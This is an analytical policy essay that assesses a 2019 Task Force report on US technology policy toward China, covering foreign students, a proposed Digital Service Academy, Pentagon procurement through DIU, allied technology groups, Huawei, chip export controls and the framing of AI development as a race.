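This approach makes sense if only a few technologies are sensitive, but it is less reassuring if investigators cannot tell which students pose a risk. The NSCAI's interim report gave some grounds for that worry: China had sent military scientists to train at American universities, and its policy of merging civilian and military research made affiliations hard to interpret. The commission nevertheless reached much the same position as the Task Force. It considered closer checks on visa applicants with warning signs, such as ties to the Chinese military, and was concerned that imprecise investigations could cast suspicion on people because of their ethnicity.

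Policy since then has alternated between targeted and sweeping measures. In May 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that supported China's military-civil fusion. The rule exempted undergraduates, consistent with the Task Force's reasoning, but the government did not publish a list of the institutions. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in February 2022 after several cases against academics failed. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. Three months later Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome, more than twice as many as were then enrolled.

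### A Digital Service Academy

The government also had trouble attracting technologists. In 2017, less than 3 percent of full-time information technology staff in federal agencies were under thirty, and 51 percent were fifty or older. The Air Force, with about 320,000 people in uniform, had some 400 enlisted members in its software development field and no officers.

The Task Force's main remedy was a US Digital Service Academy. Like the military academies, it would select students through competition and congressional appointments, charge them nothing, and require them to serve afterward, typically for five years. They would study subjects such as AI, cybersecurity and biotechnology, then become military officers or civil servants. A companion program, ROTC-T, would adapt the Reserve Officers' Training Corps for students of advanced technology. The existing corps prepares students at ordinary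 universities to become military officers.

The NSCAI's academy, by contrast, would train only civilians, for every federal department, and would take private as well as public money. A new independent agency would run it, and a board drawn from several agencies would decide which skills the government needed.

The Task Force proposed its academy first, in September 2019. Two months later, the NSCAI's interim report noted that "some" had called for a Digital Service Academy and an ROTC program for advanced technologies, with an endnote citing only the Task Force. The commission did not endorse the idea then, but by March 2021 it had made the academy one of its own recommendations.

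This is much better evidence of influence than the scholarship numbers. The commission's staff had certainly read the relevant page. They could also have heard about the idea from Schmidt, who sat on both bodies, or from Raj Shah, another Task Force member and one of the commission's sixteen advisers.

At least four more endnotes in the interim report cite the Task Force. They concern women and minorities in science, AI courses at Chinese universities, competition for foreign talent, and Chinese investment in start-ups. There is less evidence for the final report. The published summary of its chapter on government talent has four footnotes, and none mentions the Task Force. A summary usually omits most of a chapter's sources, so this hardly weakens the case.

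The idea was older than both the Task Force and the commission. An endnote in the Task Force report credits a 2017 *Foreign Policy* article by Mark Hagerott and James Stavridis, who wanted a National Cyber Academy. The Task Force broadened the subject from cybersecurity to digital technology in general and passed the proposal on to the commission, which had influence in Congress.

The Task Force and the NSCAI both discussed a one-year fellowship in which top engineering graduates would work directly for senior defense leaders. This resemblance arose differently, because both took the idea from a 2018 *Atlantic* article by Amy Zegart and Kevin Childs, which the commission cited directly. Zegart was another of the commission's advisers.

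### Whether an academy would help

The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defense think tank, objected that an academy could focus some top talent but would not train enough people. It preferred interest-free student loans and larger versions of existing scholarships. The numbers support the objection, since each of the three largest military academies graduates roughly a thousand officers a year. A new institution would also take at least four years to graduate anyone, and the Task Force wanted its whole program under way within five years.

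Training may also be the wrong problem to solve. The NSCAI concluded that the biggest obstacle was technologists' belief, often correct, that government would not give them meaningful work or modern tools. It considered this a bigger obstacle than pay or a lack of graduates. The commission had also found in its interim report that agencies already had most of the legal powers they needed to hire AI specialists, but that cautious personnel offices seldom used them. An academy's graduates would work in the same agencies, and the best of them might leave when their five-year service obligation ended.

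Congress adopted the name and a cheaper version of the idea. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2023 created a "Cyber and Digital Service Academy" at the Pentagon. The academy has no campus and instead pays for students to attend existing universities in return for government service. The Pentagon built it on a scholarship program it had run for two decades. This is closer to CSBA's recommendation than to the Task Force's.

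In December 2019 Congress authorized a program similar to ROTC-T, the Defense Civilian Training Corps, which prepares university students for civilian jobs at the Pentagon. The first four universities joined in 2023. The defense bill that authorized the program was already well advanced when the Task Force reported, so the report probably did not influence it.

### Rotations and reservists

The Task Force also wanted people to move more freely between government and industry. It proposed doubling the size of the US Digital Service, a White House team of about 185 technologists on short assignments. It recommended that more military officers work at technology companies, including small ones, and that companies let employees take leave for public service.

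In January 2025 Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the base for Elon Musk's effort to cut the government. Within weeks it had lost dozens of staff. That December the administration announced a US Tech Force to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. Companies including Apple, Google and Nvidia agreed to take part. The plan is close to what the Task Force had wanted, although it partly replaces expertise the same administration had just driven out.

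In an additional statement joined by Alana Ackerson and Steven Denning, Shah argued that short civilian assignments were not enough and that technologists also needed to serve in uniform, because only uniformed members hold military authority. Stanford and MIT each graduated more than a hundred ROTC officers in 1960, but fewer than a dozen a year by the time of the report. Fifty-nine percent of Fortune 500 chief executives were veterans in 1980, compared with 6 percent in 2019. Four-fifths of new recruits had a veteran in their extended family.

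He proposed reopening military bases in technology centers such as Boston and San Francisco, so that engineers would have military families as neighbors, and enlarging the reserves, so that people could serve part-time without giving up private careers. His evidence for the bases was largely his own experience of growing up near a large Air Force base and becoming the first in his family to enlist or take a commission. His historical comparisons also omit the draft, which ended in 1973. In 1960 a Stanford student who joined ROTC often did so to serve as an officer instead of waiting to be drafted. Nearby bases would not restore that incentive, and land in San Francisco is expensive.

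The reserves are a more practical route. The NSCAI proposed a civilian counterpart, a National Reserve Digital Corps, whose members would work for the government at least thirty-eight days a year. In 2021, Representatives Tony Gonzales and Robin Kelly introduced a bill to create a digital reserve corps, but Congress did not pass it.

In June 2025 the Army came closer to Shah's idea by commissioning four technology executives, including the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They advise the Army part-time, which gives it expertise it could not otherwise afford. But Palantir is also a major Army contractor, which creates a conflict of interest that would not arise with the young engineers Shah hoped to recruit. Congress has also reduced the authorized size of the reserves since Shah wrote, from about 825,000 reservists and National Guard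 members for fiscal 2019 to about 773,000 for fiscal 2025.

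## The proposals on Pentagon buying, alliances and trade with China

Technologists in government could advise on what to buy, but private companies would still make most of the technology, and the Pentagon was slow to buy from them. Manyika and colleagues blamed much of this on how the Pentagon ran software projects. Officials listed everything a product had to do, took bids, chose a contractor and then held it to the list. By the time the software arrived, the need had often changed. One command system still ran on an IBM computer from the 1970s.

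Pentagon contracting was also too slow for many start-ups. Investors expected most of them to earn revenue within eighteen months, but the Pentagon could take two years to award a contract, with testing and approval still to come. Many start-ups therefore concentrated on commercial customers. The Task Force accepted that aircraft, ships and submarines would always need long development and steady oversight.

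The last obstacle was distrust between technology companies and the Pentagon. Google had worked on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video, but did not renew the work after its engineers protested. It also withdrew its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon computing contract. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected to companies that shared technology in China but would not work for the American military. The Task Force took the rift seriously, though a survey it cited suggests that most technologists did not share the protesters' view. In that 2019 BuzzFeed survey of 1,000 Silicon Valley technology workers, 59 percent agreed that companies should work on military projects.

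Maven continued after Google left. Palantir became its main software supplier, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on that contract to about $1.3 billion. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, and that July it won a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million.

### The proposed remedy

The Task Force wanted every federal agency and military service to spend 0.5 to 1 percent of its budget on adopting new technology quickly. Each agency head would hire a specialist deputy from outside government for two to four years. The deputy would control money reserved for companies new to government work. The aim would be to move from proposal to contract in an average of thirty days. Congress would let the military services shift up to 10 percent of their budgets to new purposes within the year.

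The Pentagon had signed contracts this quickly before. A DARPA program called Cyber Fast Track awarded 130 contracts, each two to sixteen days after the first proposal. At one Air Force event, officials used a one-page contract and a credit card to pay fifty-one start-ups a total of $3.5 million. But the DARPA contracts averaged about $150,000, while the Pentagon's eighty-one major software programs had combined budgets of $17.9 billion. Officials can sign a small contract quickly because they lose little if it fails, so these examples are weak evidence that thirty days would be enough for a large one.

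The Pentagon's budget for fiscal 2020 was roughly $700 billion, so the set-aside would have been $3.5 billion to $7 billion a year. That is 21 to 43 times the $164 million planned that year for the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU). The gap between the set-aside and existing spending on commercial technology was smaller, because other offices also bought such technology and the military services paid for most of DIU's projects.

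### The Defense Innovation Unit under Beck and after

DIU already had a faster way to buy. Since 2016 it has published a description of the problem it wants solved instead of a detailed specification, and companies reply with a few pages or slides. The companies with the best replies pitch their ideas and negotiate an agreement to build a prototype. If the prototype works, the Pentagon can order production without holding another competition.

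The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined DIU's results in *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). DIU, which specializes in fast buying for the Pentagon, made 450 prototype awards between fiscal 2016 and 2023, and about half of the projects with a completed prototype led to production. It aimed to make each award within 60 to 90 days but missed the 90-day limit 85 percent of the time. Awards took about 172 days on average, almost six times as long as the Task Force wanted agencies to take.

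Doug Beck, a Task Force member, Apple executive and Navy Reserve captain, became DIU's director in 2023. The defense secretary had just made the unit report directly to him, as it had from 2016 to 2018, according to AIP's *Appropriators Square Off Over Defense Innovation Reform*. DIU's funding rose from $185 million in fiscal 2023 to $983 million in fiscal 2024, mostly because Congress created a $589 million fund for getting technology into use. That was still less than a quarter of the minimum the Task Force had proposed for the whole Pentagon.

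Beck shifted DIU from small trials to products that the services could buy in quantity. Beck (2025), in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, told Congress that $15 million of flexible money had helped the Army go from an idea for small drones to first use in six months. Another of the Pentagon's fast-track routes took two to five years on average. Beck directed the program he was describing, but his account shows what the Task Force hoped flexible money could do.

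Beck's largest project, Replicator, went less well. The Pentagon had promised thousands of drones by August 2025 but reportedly delivered hundreds. Beck resigned that month for reasons that were not immediately clear (Albon 2025, *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns*).

DIU has since gained money and legal powers but narrowed its focus. The July 2025 budget law gave it $2 billion (Cushman, *Pentagon Budget 2026*). A later director, Owen West, cut its technology portfolios from seven to three, which cover drones, autonomous warfare, and networks for finding and striking targets. The Task Force had also wanted the government to adopt technology in fields such as genomics, which fit poorly into the new portfolios. In October 2026 West took leave to run a new office for unmanned systems, and his deputy, Travis Metz, became acting director (Vincent 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as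 Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*).

DIU's methods have spread further than its budget would suggest. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and flexible agreements. That November, a Pentagon strategy made DIU's approach the default for buying software, according to West (2026) in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*. Vincent (2026) reported in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* that DIU also plans a new kind of contract to speed up security clearances for start-ups. These measures address the delays the Task Force complained of, but it is too early to know how well they work. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* still lists the "lagging pace" of buying innovative technology among the military's weaknesses.

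The committee recommended about $1.07 trillion for fiscal 2027, so the share the Task Force proposed would be between $5.4 billion and $10.7 billion. The Pentagon has requested $55 billion for drones alone. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) quotes a general who said the money would mostly go to rapid innovation rather than large orders of one fixed design. If Congress provided even a fifth of the request, it would exceed the Task Force's upper figure. But the Pentagon's wider $1.5 trillion plan counted on $350 billion from a separate budget bill that Congress had not yet passed.

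### Oversight and waste

Many of the rules that slow the Pentagon exist to prevent waste and corruption. The agreements DIU uses are generally exempt from federal procurement regulations and the oversight that comes with them. GAO found that DIU had set no measurable goals for Beck's strategy, so DIU could not tell whether the strategy was working. DIU officials considered a failure rate of about 50 percent to be a reasonable risk. That rate is sensible for prototypes, which are meant to reveal what does not work, but much less sensible for a billion-dollar order.

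The Task Force wanted agencies to report their results, but its only example of a result was shorter contract times, which an agency could achieve even if nobody used what it bought.

The proposal to let the services move 10 percent of their budgets was riskier. The services had about $600 billion in fiscal 2020, so they could have moved some $60 billion. At the time, Congress let the whole Pentagon transfer about $4 billion a year under its main transfer authority. In 2019 the administration used transfers to put $2.5 billion toward a wall on the Mexican border, over the objections of House committees. The Task Force wanted the services to use their freedom to support young defense-technology companies, and it conceded that Congress would need new methods of oversight. But it did not say what those methods should be, and without them the services could have diverted much more than the administration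 did for the wall.

Congress and the executive branch have continued to argue over who controls the money. In early 2026 the Pentagon planned to spend in one year the $152 billion that Congress had provided for five years, according to Federal News Network's *DoD plans to spend entire $152 billion from reconciliation bill* (2026). McDougall's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 defense budget* (2026) reports that lawmakers have supported some of the administration's spending ambitions for fiscal 2027 while resisting its plans for using the money. The 10 percent rule would worsen these concerns, most of which a small fund with a fixed purpose and published results would address.

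### The technology alliance

The Task Force wanted the State and Treasury Departments to organize its technology alliance. It named ten members: the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Estonia, Germany, India, Israel and Japan. They would coordinate export controls and reviews of foreign investment, and agree on norms for cyberspace and AI. The Commerce Department would work separately with trading partners on technical standards and the free flow of data.

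Manyika and colleagues argued for joint controls on the grounds that a country acting alone mostly hurts its own companies. They cited satellites as an example. The United States had tightly restricted sales of space technology to China for three decades, yet China became a space power. American firms, which had held 83 percent of the commercial satellite business in 1999, were down to 40 percent by 2018. The Task Force also cited an ITIF estimate that new controls could cost American exporters between $14.1 billion and $56.3 billion over five years, depending partly on how well other countries cooperated.

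The list of members left out the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which was a serious gap. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea dominates advanced memory. The Task Force left room for up to five more countries, but the ten it named could not have controlled the supply of advanced chips on their own.

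The alliance would also have cooperated with China on a few shared problems, with Chinese agencies, universities and companies joining research on carbon capture, hydrogen fuel, water and resilient food supplies. In a statement that Alana Ackerson, Steven Denning and Jerry Yang joined, Laura Tyson called for a "moonshot" on climate change that China would be invited to take part in.

In its 2021 final report, the NSCAI proposed a similar group of democracies, which it called an Emerging Technology Coalition. It also had a more specific plan for chips, under which the United States would work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China advanced chipmaking equipment, with the aim of staying two generations ahead.

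Governments have since built several smaller groups instead of one alliance:

| Group | Members | Work | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-EU Trade and Technology Council (2021) | United States and European Union | Export controls, investment reviews, standards, AI | Sixth meeting in April 2024 was the last before Trump returned to office |
| AUKUS (2021) | Australia, Britain, United States | Nuclear-powered submarines; joint work on AI, quantum technology and other military technologies | Survived a Pentagon review that ended in December 2025 |
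| Pax Silica (December 2025) | Seven founding signatories, including Japan, South Korea and Britain | Supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centers | Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026 |

The Trade and Technology Council came closest to doing the work the Task Force had described, and its members coordinated export controls on Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. But it depended on political goodwill that did not last. AUKUS is much narrower, but it is more durable because it rests on a defense agreement. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its military trade with Australia and Britain from licensing. Pax Silica includes more of the countries that matter for chips, and once India joined, it had six of the ten countries the Task Force had named. However, its founding declaration is not binding, and the group's main purpose is to secure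 supplies rather than to restrict sales.

The Task Force warned that tariffs on friendly countries would make such cooperation harder. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on all the other countries on its list. The Supreme Court struck down many of these tariffs in February 2026, but he quickly imposed new ones under a different law.

### Huawei and 5G

Huawei was the first large test of the Task Force's approach. By 2019 the company had signed forty contracts for 5G equipment, and no American company made the equipment that connects phones to a network. The Task Force agreed with the administration that Huawei was a security risk and that American networks should exclude it, but considered the May 2019 ban on selling American components to Huawei too blunt. Trump then weakened his case by agreeing during trade talks to lift part of the ban, which suggested that security was negotiable.

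The Task Force expected that many allies would keep using Huawei and that the United States would have to accept this. It proposed shared standards for inspecting equipment, and loans to help developing countries buy from Huawei's European rivals, Ericsson and Nokia. It opposed threats to stop sharing intelligence with allies. At home, it wanted regulators to open up more mid-band radio frequencies, which carry signals farther than the high-band ones that the United States favored. The Federal Communications Commission auctioned a large block of mid-band frequencies for $81 billion in 2020–21.

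The forecast about allies was partly wrong. In January 2020, despite American efforts to dissuade it, Britain decided to let Huawei supply a limited part of its 5G network. That May Washington barred chipmakers anywhere from using American tools to make Huawei's chips. As a result, British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for the security of Huawei's products, and in July the government ordered their removal from the network by 2027.

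The effect on Huawei itself was less lasting. Its revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021 but had nearly returned to its 2020 peak by 2024. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China. The Task Force had predicted this kind of response.

### Whether slowing China down has worked

A better test began in October 2022, when the Biden administration stopped sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The United States acted alone at first, but Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls in 2023. The controls covered a fairly narrow set of products, as the Task Force had wanted, but had the much broader purpose of holding back the whole country's computing power, not just keeping certain goods from its military.

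There is good evidence that the controls hurt China's AI industry. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while the American company Nvidia was selling millions.

The export controls did not prevent Chinese companies from building strong AI models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released one that performed about as well as a model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. But DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on chips that Nvidia designed to stay just within the 2022 limits and that Washington banned in 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore stronger evidence that the 2022 limits had a loophole than that export controls don't work.

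Sales of chipmaking equipment to China support the Task Force's argument for acting with allies. A House committee reported in October 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had spent $38 billion in 2024 with five leading American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. Because the three countries' rules differed, Japanese and Dutch suppliers had been able to sell to some Chinese companies that American suppliers were barred from selling to.

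The Task Force also warned that controls would push China to make its own chips. China has tried to do so, but it started long before the controls. Manyika and colleagues described a 2014 Chinese plan, worth at least $100 billion, to produce 70 percent of the chips that Chinese industry used. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips.

In her additional statement, Tyson argued for a more careful version of the Task Force's position. She thought restrictions might slow China's progress but would not stop it, and would come at a large cost to American companies. She wanted the government to restrict only technologies essential to national security, and to do so together with allies. The evidence so far mostly supports her view, though even a delay of a year or two can be valuable in a field that moves as fast as AI.

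American policy has since become harder to classify. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then reversed the decision in July. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. The Commerce Department issued the rules in January 2026. Officials argued that it was better for Chinese companies to depend on American chips than to develop their own, which is close to the Task Force's reasoning in 2019. But Beijing discouraged companies from buying the American chips, and resuming sales after a cutoff may not restore China's earlier dependence on them.

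China has also learned to use export controls. In October 2025 it announced sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It suspended them for a year after Washington made concessions. In November the CFR panel on economic security published *Leading the Race for Tomorrow's Technologies* (2025), which proposed reducing such vulnerabilities through larger mineral stockpiles, American production of key parts for data centers, and an Economic Security Center at the Commerce Department. Tyson had similarly written in 2019 that the United States might need its own sources of critical products.

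This doesn't settle whether outpacing China works better than slowing it down, because only slowing it down has had a serious trial. The United States tightened its controls far beyond what the Task Force recommended, but never raised federal research spending as the report urged. The two approaches are compatible, since chip controls cost the Treasury little and a government can pay for more research while enforcing them.

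### Treating AI as a race

Some critics reject the goal of outpacing China. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that calling AI development a race is dangerous even if the description is wrong. Developers who believe they are in a race have a reason to skimp on safety, and governments have a reason to distrust offers of cooperation, so talk of a race can start one.

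Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the opposite view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that the competition is real whatever people call it, and that a comfortable lead gives a country time to be cautious. With a two-year lead, it can pause to fix a dangerous system, which it may not dare to do if it is only two months ahead.

The reply works only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead for safety. The Task Force planned to use the lead for economic and military advantage. It proposed that allies work on norms for AI, with no role for China. It recognized that rivals could work together on climate change and pandemics, because both sides would suffer if they failed. The same reasoning could apply to accidents with powerful AI systems, but the Task Force did not make that argument.
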